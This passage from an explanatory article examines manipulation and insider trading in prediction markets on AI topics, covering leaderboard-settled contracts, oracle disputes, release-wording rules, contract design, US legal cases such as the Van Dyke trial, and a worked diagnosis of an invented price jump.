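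A rule change provided a stronger test. The researchers posted their first version on 30 June, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would stop settling on a single reading of the price. From 14 August it used the average over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. The table shows how often the less likely side won in the 79 days before the change and the 79 days after it, both in ordinary contracts and in those where a late burst of orders favoured that side.

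| Chance that traders gave the favourite | Before: ordinary contracts | Before: late push for the underdog | After: ordinary contracts | After: late push for the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40.4% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 32.2% | 58.8% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 10.2% | 49.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

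The drop in successful pushes does not by itself prove intent, because averaging would blunt any late order, whatever its purpose. On Binance, the share of five-minute periods with such a large burst fell from 10.3 to 6.2 percent, and the extra orders in close contests disappeared. This is stronger evidence of intent, because people buying Bitcoin for other reasons would have had no reason to stop.

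Dai and colleagues have weaker evidence about who the manipulators were. They label as manipulators 821 wallets that made at least $2,000 across five or more flagged contracts, and find that these wallets gained $8.2 million on flagged contracts while breaking even on others. Lucky wallets would show the same pattern, because the researchers selected wallets for their profits only on the flagged contracts. The same objection applies to a later group of 921 wallets, whose profits on flagged contracts fell from $7.4 million before the rule change to $8,000 after it. The researchers acknowledge that luck could explain some of the winners, and they could not see whether the wallets' owners had placed the Binance orders. The $8.2 million is therefore a rough estimate of what manipulators earned.

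The Polymarket contract was vulnerable even though the Bitcoin market on Binance was about thirty times larger. In a typical five minutes, people traded about 105,000 shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But Bitcoin's price typically moved by only 0.066 percent in that time, so a small push to the price at the end could be enough to change which side won.

Other contracts share this weakness if they pay all or nothing at a threshold, depend on a single reading, and are close to the threshold at that reading. Anthropic's first day of trading met all three conditions. Based on 18.0 billion shares, the closing price was five cents below the boundary between two of Polymarket's ranges. Moving the closing price of such a large company would probably have cost far more than anyone could win in a market that had been so small two weeks earlier, but a leaderboard may be much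 cheaper to move.

### Contracts that settle on a leaderboard

Polymarket settles its main contracts on the best AI model using Arena, the site formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena. Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of unnamed models. The rules for the 2026 year-end contract, as copied in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, use the text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December. If the site is down, the contract uses the first check after it comes back. The last tie-break is alphabetical order, which puts Google ahead of xAI.

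The contract uses the ranking without "style control", an adjustment that reduces the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers. A separate contract for June used the same leaderboard with the adjustment on, and had about $1 million of volume from 1,747 traders, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)*. The two settings can put different companies first, so traders have to know which one applies.

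*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 conference paper, found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking on Arena if the site had no bot protection or other defences. The result comes from an offline simulation, not the live site. The researchers worked with Arena's operators, who already limited how fast people could vote and screened for suspicious users. The operators were also adding logins and further checks that voters were human.

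Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* argues that traders with no connection to an AI company could now profit by distorting its rank. Castle sells bot detection, so it has an interest in warning about this, but the traders' incentive is real. Before prediction markets, an outsider gained little from moving a model up a public ranking.

AI companies can also affect their own rankings without false votes. A 2025 study led by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, found that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI could test models privately on the site and publish only their best results. If ten equally good versions had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be almost 8 points too high on average. The Decoder reports that the study concluded the site's dynamics favour larger US firms, and notes that Cohere may be among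 those at a disadvantage.

In April 2025 Arena's operators said they were updating their policies after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to win votes and differed from the one it released. Employees who choose which version to submit, and when, can influence a contract's outcome while doing their ordinary jobs.

Some contracts settle on a model's first score. One depended on Claude Mythos's first coding score on Arena and would normally settle at noon on the day after the model appeared (Polymarket Explorer, *Claude Mythos*). Early scores usually rest on fewer votes than later ones, so chance and deliberate attempts to sway the score matter more. A hundred votes cast to influence the score would be a sixth of 600 votes, but only 0.2 percent of about 50,000.

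Kalshi's market on the LiveBench coding table does not depend on votes, but people can still affect its outcome. In August, a model that the small company Abacus.AI had adapted from the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fifth with 82.47 points, 3.5 points behind the leader. Kalshi did not list Abacus.AI, so a win for it would have made the Yes shares in all nine contracts worthless. Experts whose forecasts 商傳媒 reported put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5 percent. Someone who held No shares in every listed company would gain from helping an unlisted entrant win.

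Kalshi's rule against counting later revisions prevents endless arguments, but under it a trader who distorted the table would still be paid even if LiveBench corrected it an hour after the deadline.

A distorted leaderboard would also be harder to detect than a distorted Bitcoin price. Dai and colleagues had 16,073 contracts to study from less than two months, while a monthly leaderboard contract settles twelve times a year. A distorted Bitcoin price partly reverses within seconds, but false votes would keep affecting the ranking until the operators removed them. Only the operators can see who voted and when.

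### When token holders decide the result

A trader can also profit by influencing the decision on whether the event happened. When someone proposes a result on Polymarket's oracle, others usually have two hours to challenge it by putting up a bond of about $750, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA, the oracle's cryptocurrency, vote on it. They submit hidden votes and reveal them afterwards, so they cannot copy one another. The process takes about two days.

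UMA votes are weighted by the number of tokens held, and a voter may also hold a position in the disputed contract. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, equal to 30 percent of the average turnout. All UMA tokens were worth $95 million, while the contract on whether the Ukrainian president had worn a suit had $242 million in trading volume. That comparison overstates the temptation to manipulate the vote, because volume counts every trade and large holders' own tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes.

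A dispute in June 2026 shows how far a contract's price can be from what happened. The contract was on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of Bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, at an average of $77,135. Someone twice proposed resolving the contract to No, and others challenged it both times, which sent the question to a vote. At that point Yes cost 12 cents, according to The Defiant (2026).

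The sale took place before the deadline, but the public learned of it afterwards, so traders were betting on how token holders would read the rules. The contract had drawn more than $60 million of volume, while the sale that set off the dispute was worth about $2.5 million. A company that holds far more Bitcoin than that can make or delay such a sale at little cost, so anyone with influence over the decision had considerable power over the contract.

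Traders can have long disputes over a single word in a contract. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that, in the same month, a $345 million contract on a peace deal with Iran was stuck because traders disagreed over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent".

The word "released" is often the difficult one in AI contracts. Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, the model counts as released only if Anthropic publicly announces that the general public can use it. A closed beta, private access, or a placeholder or mislabelled version name on the company's website does not count. The main source is official information from Anthropic, but a consensus of credible reporting can also count.

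These rules settle many cases in advance but leave others open to dispute. A company may open a model to paying subscribers in one country, call it a preview, or switch it on at 11 p.m. and announce it the next morning. Claude Fable 5 was still offline at the end of June 2026, so a contract on its release by June 30 could pay Yes even though nobody could use the model that day.

The company's choice of label may also decide how the market resolves. If a launch team calls a product a "research preview", traders may argue for days over whether it counts as a release, and a team member with a position in the market could favor the label that benefits it. A sharp fall in the price after such a launch may come from doubts about the wording rather than new information about the model.

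### Contract designs that reduce the risk

US law bars exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. Exchanges can make interference less profitable in several ways, and averaging results over time has the best evidence behind it. If a leaderboard contract used the average score over 14 days, a 20-point distortion on one day would move the result by only 1.4 points. The protection is weaker for votes than for Bitcoin prices, because false votes cast early in the period affect the score on every later day, but the leaderboard's operators would have time to find and remove them. Averaging also changes the question being bet on, since a company that released the best model two days before the deadline could lose to one that had led for most of the two weeks.

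Lengthening the contract also helped in the Bitcoin case. In Dai and colleagues' model, extra rounds of ordinary trading make the price less likely to be near the threshold at the end, and the chance that one push decides the result eventually falls to zero. Lengthening a launch contract helps little, because an engineer can still delay a release planned for the last few days.

A launch date cannot be averaged, but the payment can change gradually with the date. In the earlier example, one share paid $1 if the model missed its deadline and nothing otherwise. Suppose a share instead paid a thirtieth of a dollar for each day until the launch, up to 30 days. A three-day delay would then add 10 cents to each share, and the engineer's 10,000 shares would gain $1,000, less than the $4,000 expected cost of acting. Readers may find this kind of share less convenient, because its price would measure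 the expected launch date instead of the probability of meeting a deadline.

Using several sources helps only if a trader cannot move them all at once. The Bitcoin contracts already used a price that combined many exchanges, but manipulation still worked because traders who profit from price gaps keep prices on the exchanges close together. Arena and LiveBench are more independent, since votes on Arena do not change test scores on LiveBench.

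The way a contract combines its sources also affects how easily a trader can manipulate it. A Polymarket contract on Google's Gemini 3 resolved Yes only if Google led Arena on 31 January 2026 and the model scored at least 40 percent on two difficult benchmarks. A trader would have had to influence all three results to force a Yes, but only one to force a No. Requiring two of the three would have protected against manipulation in either direction.

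Position limits cap how much a trader can gain by influencing the outcome. A limit of 5,000 shares would have reduced the engineer's gain from $7,500 to $3,750, just below the cost of acting. Dai and colleagues suggest such limits for the Bitcoin contracts but could not test them. Limits are easier to enforce on Kalshi, which identifies its customers, than on Polymarket's international exchange, where one person can open many wallets. Limits also restrict honest traders with good information, which leaves less money to correct a false price.

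Both exchanges already ban trading by people who can influence the outcome. For a launch date, those people are mostly the company's staff, whose names are held by the company, while the exchange holds the trading records. Company rules against using confidential information may not clearly cover an employee who bets on a delay and then causes it. For a leaderboard, anyone who can vote has a little influence, so banning them all would exclude much of the public. The exchange would also have to rely on the leaderboard's operators to recognise coordinated votes.

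## What the law forbids and what investigators can see

An exchange can fine or ban an engineer who bets on a leaked launch date. To convict the engineer of a crime, prosecutors need records that the exchange does not hold and a law that covers event contracts. In the US, the CFTC enforces the main law, the Commodity Exchange Act, which Congress first wrote for markets in farm products. In December 2026, a federal court in Manhattan selected the first jury for a criminal case of alleged insider trading on a prediction market.

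### What the government has to prove

Section 6(c)(1) of the Act prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with a swap, a futures contract or the sale of a commodity. The CFTC applies it through Rule 180.1, which it modelled on Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against insider trading in shares, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026). Courts treat insider trading as a form of fraud. Under the misappropriation theory, someone who has promised to keep information confidential deceives its owner by secretly using it for profit.

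Knowing more than other traders is not fraud. When Congress gave the CFTC its anti-fraud power, it barred the agency from requiring anyone to disclose nonpublic information that may affect the price, unless withholding it would make something they had said misleading. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* reproduces most of the clause. The French trader Théo could therefore bet on his unpublished poll, because he had paid for it and had no duty to anyone to keep it confidential. A lab employee who bets on a launch date, by contrast, is using information that belongs to the lab.

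Many AI leaks would fall between these two cases. DLA Piper says the duty is less clear for people who learn something informally and never sign an agreement, such as campaign volunteers. A model tester's flatmate who overhears a launch date is in a similar position. The firm suggests the government may look to a securities rule under which a duty can also come from a habit of sharing confidences or a close family tie.

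Officials face a stricter provision, which lawyers call the Eddie Murphy Rule after the star of *Trading Places*, a 1983 film in which traders use a stolen crop report. It bars federal employees, members of Congress and court staff from trading on nonpublic information they got through their positions, or passing it to others to trade on. The recipients may not trade on it either.

Price manipulation is a separate offence, and the government usually has to prove more about the market.

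| Offence | What the government must prove | What it need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading under Rule 180.1 | The trader knowingly or recklessly used material nonpublic information in breach of a duty to its source | That the trades moved the price |
| Misuse of government information | A federal employee got the information through the job and traded on it for personal gain | That the trader deceived anyone |
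| Price manipulation | The trader was able to move the price, meant to make it artificial and succeeded | That the trader had inside information |
| Attempted price manipulation | The trader meant to make the price artificial and acted on that intention | That the price moved |
| Wire fraud | The trader used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception | That the contract was a swap |

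The first four offences apply only if the contract comes under the Act.

The hard part of a manipulation case is proving intent. In 2018 a federal judge in Manhattan cleared the trading firm DRW of manipulating an interest-rate contract. The firm's bids had raised the daily settlement price of contracts it already held, but the judge found that DRW considered the contract underpriced and was willing to trade at the prices it bid. Buying that moves the price is legal if the buyer believes the new price is right. The anonymous trader who lost $6.88 million supporting Mitt Romney's odds in 2012 could have offered the same defence.

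A trader who influences the outcome is harder to classify. If an engineer bets against a launch and then delays it, the price may be accurate, so a charge of creating an artificial price fits poorly. But the engineer has betrayed the employer, which may be enough to violate Rule 180.1. The question was still unsettled in March 2026, when the CFTC asked the public how its rules should treat events that one or a few people control, as Dechert notes.

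### The case against Gannon Van Dyke

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, helped plan and carry out the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors say he had access to classified information about the raid from around 8 December. On 26 December he allegedly opened a Polymarket account called Burdensome-Mix. He then placed about 13 bets, all on Yes, in contracts such as whether Maduro would be out by the end of January and whether US forces would enter Venezuela. He staked about $34,000 and made about $410,000.

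The bets paid about $13 for every dollar staked, so if the prices were fair, an uninformed person would have had roughly a 1 in 13 chance of doing as well. Winning 13 bets is little more evidence than winning one, because nearly all of them depended on the same event. Many people had probably bet on Maduro's fall at long odds, and some of them were bound to win. The dates are stronger evidence, because the account opened 18 days after Van Dyke allegedly gained access and eight days before the raid.

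Prosecutors charged Van Dyke in April with three offences under the Commodity Exchange Act, as well as wire fraud and an unlawful monetary transaction. The CFTC filed a civil case at the same time, its first over insider trading in event contracts. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His lawyers do not concede that he made the trades, and they argue that he could have relied on public information. "Our defense is that all of this information was out there," his lawyer Mark Geragos said on 1 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

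That argument has some merit, since the US had been building up forces near Venezuela for months. But everyone else could see that too, and traders still gave the events low odds. Someone can lawfully disagree with the market about public facts, so the jury has to consider whether an analyst without the mission plans would have made these bets in those eight days. Prosecutors intend to call members of Van Dyke's unit, probably in disguise and under pseudonyms.

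The defence has also argued that Van Dyke kept his promises because he never revealed anything about the operation. Judge Margaret Garnett ruled that his lawyers may not present this to the jury as a defence to insider trading, though she may reconsider if he testifies. Under the misappropriation theory, a trader commits the offence by secretly using the information, even if he reveals it to no one.

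Another defence lawyer, Zach Intrater, argued in October that nobody had been defrauded. "Who does he pay restitution to?" he asked (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Prosecutors can answer that the defendant deceived the government, which owned the information. The blockchain also records the wallets that took the other side of the bets, but their owners may be hard to find, and some would have lost the same money to another buyer.

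Garnett refused to dismiss the charges. The court selected jurors on 7 December. Opening statements were due the next day, according to Fisher (2026), *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet on Nicolás Maduro's*.

### Whether an event contract is a swap

Garnett left for trial the question of whether the contracts were swaps, which could decide three of the five charges. The Act covers swaps, including contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Prosecutors say that a US attack on Venezuela and the removal of its president plainly fit that definition. The defence lawyer Daniela Manzi replied, "This is gambling, not hedging," and argued that a swap needs a direct connection to an economic outcome. Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth.

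Appeals courts disagree about the definition, mainly in disputes over whether states can apply their gambling laws to sports contracts on Kalshi. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled for Kalshi. On 28 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected key parts of the Third Circuit's reasoning. According to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, this makes Supreme Court review much more likely.

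Two rulings from the Manhattan court that is trying Van Dyke also went against the exchanges. In July a judge refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*). In November another judge found that sports contracts on the exchange Novig are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). Neither decision binds Garnett, and a football result usually matters less to the economy than the fall of a government. Prosecutors argue that the Maduro contracts are "inherently economic" and would pass even the Sixth Circuit's test (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

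Contracts on an AI company's valuation or a model's release date should pass most versions of the test, because these events directly affect investors, customers and competitors. Contracts on AI rankings are less certain to pass. In its case against the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo, the CFTC argues that a list of popular searches has economic consequences, and Morrison Foerster describes the list as part of a commercially significant marketing event. If courts accept the CFTC's argument, contracts on AI leaderboards should pass easily.

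The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, may also try to regulate some AI contracts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets*, the SEC has suggested that it could claim jurisdiction over contracts that resemble swaps on securities or concern events at a particular company. A contract on the value of Anthropic, now a listed company, is an obvious candidate.

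If event contracts are not swaps, prosecutors can still charge insiders with wire fraud, but they would find it much harder to charge a price manipulator. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and a manipulator who accepts a loss on the contract in exchange for a headline may have obtained neither.

Congress applied the rules on swaps to foreign activity only if it has a direct and significant connection with US commerce or is meant to evade the rules. Van Dyke is an American soldier, and Polymarket has its headquarters in Manhattan, so the connection in his case is fairly strong. Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland and allegedly bet on Polymarket's international exchange, which is closed to Americans, so prosecutors have to rely more on the data having belonged to a US company. An employee at an AI lab's London office who bet on the same exchange could also argue that the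 connection is too weak.

Wire fraud covers only property, and confidential information does not always count as property. In 2025 the federal appeals court for New York overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former manager at the digital art marketplace OpenSea who had bought items he knew the site was about to feature. The court held that the jury should have been required to find that the information had commercial value to OpenSea.

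Google can point to a marketing campaign and an internal tool with a red "Confidential" banner as evidence that the information was its property. An AI lab could make a similar case for a launch date or an unreleased benchmark score. The argument fits Van Dyke's case less well because the government does not sell military plans. In 2022 the same appeals court decided that a health agency's confidential regulatory plans were not property under the fraud laws. The wire fraud charge against Van Dyke therefore has a weakness of its own, even though it does not depend on the swap question.

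### Who can see what

Most of these legal questions arise only after someone has connected a trade to a person and that person to a secret. Usually, no single observer has the information to make both connections.

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain researchers | Every completed trade on Polymarket's international exchange, and payments between wallets | Names, cancelled orders, and accounts on Kalshi |
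| Exchanges | Orders, log-ins, devices and payment details, plus verified names on Kalshi | What a customer saw at work, and trades on other exchanges |
| Employers | Who opened which file, and when | Their employees' trading accounts |
| Prosecutors | All of these records, if a court or grand jury orders their release | Conversations that left no record |

In the Google case, prosecutors combined blockchain data with a payment processor's records and Google's access logs. Prosecutors need a reason to request private records, and in this case outsiders had already grown suspicious of the account.

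Polymarket says it flagged the trading in the Van Dyke case to the authorities and helped investigators. The exchange lacked Kalshi's identity checks, but it had other records. Prosecutors say Van Dyke changed the email addresses linked to his accounts and asked Polymarket to delete his profile, giving a false reason for the request. According to McKool Smith, this happened as the public began to notice the bets. An attempt to hide is evidence against someone who says they relied on public news, but a lucky winner who feared being accused might do the same.

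Kalshi's early cases involved people who were easy to connect with their bets. In February 2026 the CFTC publicised two cases in which the exchange itself had punished the traders. One was a political candidate who traded on his own election through an account in his own name. The other worked for a company affiliated with a YouTube channel and traded on contracts about the channel. The candidate could have been betting on private polls, trying to make his campaign look stronger or simply optimistic, but Kalshi did not have to determine his motive because its rules bar people from trading on events they can influence.

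Kalshi's October 2026 review of the small winning bets on the next White House press secretary was harder, because some small bets win by luck. Suppose 300 people each bet $50, spread evenly across 15 names. About 20 will be right without knowing anything. Only the exchange can see all 300 accounts and check whether the winners opened theirs recently, share a device or have links to the White House. Outsiders can't count the losing bettors, because Kalshi does not publish trades by account. The winning bets would also be too small to be flagged by the screens that researchers have built for Polymarket.

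The volume of trading makes such checks difficult. Traders on Kalshi exchanged $98 billion of contracts in October 2026, according to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026). Most of that trading had nothing to do with AI or politics, and a surveillance team has to find a $50 bet in it.

A new CFTC rule, approved on 23 November, will give regulators some of the information that only employers now have. US exchanges will have to send the agency a daily file listing each trader's name, address, occupation and employer, and anyone with a financial interest of 10 percent or more in the account. They will also have to publish every trade promptly and report by noon on the next business day how each contract settled and what source they used. The new reporting begins on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting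 Rule*). Exchanges have until about the end of November 2027 to supply the identity files.

The CFTC could then list every account whose owner works at OpenAI and check which of them held contracts on an OpenAI launch. That would be a far better starting point than the 60 anonymous wallets that Unusual Whales flagged. Someone could still give a false employer or trade through a friend. The rule covers exchanges registered in the US, such as Kalshi and Polymarket US, but the suspicious bets on OpenAI and Google were on Polymarket's international exchange.

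### New rules, bills and the law abroad

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a second rule, on contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. Fisher describes it as a prohibition. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes a two-step test, in which the agency first decides whether a contract involves a listed activity and then whether it is contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). A US exchange seeking to list something like the Maduro contracts would probably face this test. Contracts on AI launches, rankings and valuations are outside the listed activities, but a contract on whether an AI agent will carry out a major cyberattack might fall within them.

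Representative Ritchie Torres of New York introduced a bill in January 2026 to stop elected officials, political appointees and executive branch employees from trading event contracts on government matters when they have inside information. The Eddie Murphy Rule already covers much of this if event contracts are swaps, so the bill would matter most if the courts decide that they are not. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It would not cover staff at private AI labs.

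States are relying on gambling law. In September New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Polymarket, alleging that it is an illegal and unlicensed gambling business. The CFTC has sued three states to defend its authority over the exchanges. If the states win, New York could close a market to its residents, but gambling licences do little to help identify who traded on a leak.

Regulators in many other countries also treat event contracts as gambling. The French gambling authority examined Polymarket after Théo's bets in 2024, and the site stopped taking bets from people in France. Switzerland added the site to its block list that November, but this evidently did not prevent the bets that US prosecutors attribute to Spagnuolo.

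The swap dispute doesn't arise in British law, because cheating at gambling is an offence whatever the legal status of the bet. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people, including former Conservative politicians and party officials, over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. A Google DeepMind employee in London who bet on a Gemini launch with a British bookmaker could face the same charge.

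### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued that manipulators can improve prices, also thinks that insiders should be free to trade. In his view, a prediction market exists to produce accurate forecasts, so it should welcome the people who know most, and organisations should guard their own secrets. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in late 2025 that it was good for the market when people with an edge brought information to it. But after Van Dyke's arrest, the company said "Insider trading has no place on Polymarket", according to Manchester Times' *Soldier’s insider trading case puts prediction markets to the test*. The CFTC took the argument for insider trading seriously enough to ask the public in March whether trading by better-informed participants is useful.

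Some evidence suggests that insiders make prices more accurate. In Kyle's model, a single insider's trades eventually bring the price to its true value. The newly opened accounts that Gomez-Cram and colleagues flagged moved prices unusually far per dollar traded, mostly in the right direction, although the researchers had selected accounts that made money.

The public can still gain little from insider trading. Van Dyke allegedly traded for about a week on one of the most important secrets of the year, and prosecutors say the odds were low when he bought. Insiders profit by concealing what they know, and one with $34,000 to spend may move the price only a little. They also tend to trade late, and a price that rises hours before an AI launch gives the public a forecast that is useful only for those hours.

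Critics answer that insiders drive other traders away. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, insiders widen the bid-ask spread and uninformed traders bear the cost. If those traders leave, the market becomes thinner and cheaper to manipulate. Hanson's approach can address this if someone wants the forecast enough to pay a market maker to accept the losses, and he designed an automated market maker that does so with a fixed maximum loss.

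Evidence from share markets partly supports the critics. In a 2002 study of 103 countries, Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that investors accepted lower returns after a country first prosecuted someone for insider trading, but not after it passed a law against the practice. This fits the idea that investors demand higher returns when they risk trading against insiders, though countries that begin to prosecute may also be improving their markets in other ways.

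Nobody has clearly shown that traders are leaving prediction markets. US trading volume rose 64 percent between September and October 2026, while the Van Dyke and Google cases were in the news. Much of that volume is in sports, so it is weak evidence about contracts on AI launches, where more of the trading may come from people who know the answer. A better test would compare spreads and the number of active traders in release-date contracts before and after reports of a leak.

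The other objection is that the trades expose secrets. Van Dyke's bets were on a public blockchain a week before the raid, where the Venezuelan government could have seen them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that professional traders already seem to copy wallets that look like military insiders, which makes the signal easier to notice. Hanson's argument conflicts with the critics' here, because a trade that gave the public more information about the raid would also have given its target more warning.

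Leaks of an AI lab's secrets rarely endanger lives, and competitors are the most likely to gain from learning a launch date early. Leaks about dangerous capabilities can be more serious. A sharp move in a contract on whether a lab will withdraw a model could alert attackers to a weakness before the lab has fixed it, without helping users protect themselves.

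## Diagnosing a sharp move in an AI market

In this invented example, a Polymarket contract on whether an AI lab will release its next model by 30 June trades at 30 cents at 2:00 p.m. on 16 June. By 2:40 it trades at 62 cents, and no news has appeared. All numbers about the lab, its market and its traders are illustrative, including the probabilities and likelihood ratios used to diagnose the move. Figures from real markets have a named source.

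Before any investigation, the possible causes of a sudden move in either direction are a mistaken large bettor (45 percent), outside analysis (25 percent), inside information (20 percent), price manipulation (8 percent) and outcome manipulation (2 percent). These probabilities are judgements, because nobody has measured how often each cause occurs. The mistaken bettor ranks highest because one confident person can easily move a thinly traded contract.

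Nechepurenko found that 87.5 percent of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. If such contracts accounted for 70 percent of all unexplained jumps, the date format would multiply the odds of inside information by only 1.25, raising its probability from about 17 percent to 20 percent.

Each check then multiplies these figures by a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence is under a given explanation divided by how likely it is if a mistaken bettor is buying. The mistaken bettor's ratio is therefore always 1. A ratio of 3 for inside information means the evidence is three times as likely if an insider is buying as if a mistaken bettor is.

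### Wording, public clues and money

What the buyers are betting on depends on the market's rules. For the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Polymarket counted open betas and open waiting lists, and accepted smaller or specialised versions of the model, according to Orrery, a third-party site that tracks Polymarket's markets. Under *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's standard rules for such contracts, a release counts even if only some paying members get access. Both exchanges exclude closed betas. Traders who read the rules carefully can sometimes profit from such details, but in the invented case nothing the lab has launched qualifies under any reading, so the ratio for outside analysis is 0.8. The ratio for outcome manipulation is 0.3, because an employee can delay a launch more easily than speed it up and so would usually buy No.

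The next step is to search public code, documentation, leaderboards and the press for clues dated before 2:00 p.m. The search should cover several days because a jump may be a late response to an old clue. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that prediction markets react quickly to conspicuous news but absorb it less fully when trading is thin. Suppose a search would find a persuasive clue 70 percent of the time for an outside analyst, 25 percent for an insider or outcome manipulator, and 10 percent for a mistaken bettor or price manipulator. Relative to that last group, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33, for outside analysis and 0.75 / 0.90, or 0.83, for inside information and outcome manipulation.

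The buyers took 20,000 shares at an average of 46 cents, for $9,200. Real release contracts can be this thin. Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* showed $13,900 of liquidity in the contract for 30 September 2026, and an average daily move of 1.8 points across the group. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the median cost of a five-point move in technology markets was $8,144, so the invented market is several times cheaper to move. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found more depth at extreme prices, and its estimate implies that a contract at 50 cents has about a fifth of the depth of an otherwise similar one at 5 cents.

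If the shares are still worth 30 cents, the buyers overpaid by $3,200. A manipulator could afford that, and a mistaken bettor would not realize they had overpaid, so the speed of the buying is more useful evidence. With two weeks left and no news to race against, an informed buyer would normally have bought slowly. Outside analysis, inside information and outcome manipulation therefore each get 0.7, and price manipulation gets 1.5.

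### Separating whether from when

The contract asks two questions at once: whether the lab will release the model, and whether it will do so by 30 June. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, separate the two by reading all the contracts on one question with different deadlines, which they call a deadline ladder, as a single forecast of the date:

price for deadline d = π × G(d)

Here π is the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and G(d) is the probability that the event happens by d if it happens by the latest deadline at all. A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents and the one for a strike by 31 December cost 75. Traders thought a strike was likely, but gave it only a 27 percent chance (0.20 / 0.75) of coming by the end of February if it came that year.

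Fan and colleagues used every Polymarket trade up to September 2026 and grouped 1,551 contracts on geopolitical conflicts into 338 ladders. They scored each day's forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Because π and G are multiplied, the score splits exactly into one part for whether the event happens and another for when. They compared the first part with how often similar events happen, and the second with a forecast that keeps π but gives the event the same chance on every remaining day.

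Prices added 0.25 bits of information per ladder per day about whether an event would happen, but only 0.04 bits, about an eighth of the total, about when. The interval for how much prices improved on a forecast that gives every day the same chance includes zero. One day before the first public report, the main contract was priced at 50 cents or more for 56 percent of unscheduled events and for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were public. For the 42 events where prices the day before implied a date, that date was typically 18 days too late.

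Traders won and lost more money on timing than on whether events would happen. An estimated 7.0 to 10.7 percent of accounts that had made timing bets in at least ten ladders seemed skilled at timing. But no group's recent purchases improved on current prices in predicting whether an event would occur within days. Fan and colleagues conclude that timing profits alone are not a sign that traders knew the date.

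Fan and colleagues studied only geopolitical events, from 45 storylines. Launch dates differ because a lab chooses its own date and dozens of employees may know it. A leak could therefore put much better timing information into the price of a release contract than they usually found.

Real release contracts form ladders too. In August 2026, traders gave OpenAI's GPT-6 a 59 percent chance of release by 15 September and a 72 percent chance by the end of that month, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). Dividing the first figure by the second gives an 82 percent chance that, if the model was released by the end of September, it would be out by the 15th. The price for release by the end of September had been about 78 percent in July, before OpenAI announced that it had slowed the release because of cybersecurity risks. A dated public announcement like that can explain a change in price.

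### Other dates and other exchanges

In the invented case, the contracts for 30 June, 31 July and 30 September stood at 30, 55 and 75 cents before the jump, so G for 30 June was 0.30 / 0.75, or 40 percent. After the jump they stood at 62, 64 and 76 cents, and G was 82 percent. Almost all of the change is in the implied timing of the event, since the 30 September contract rose by only 1 cent.

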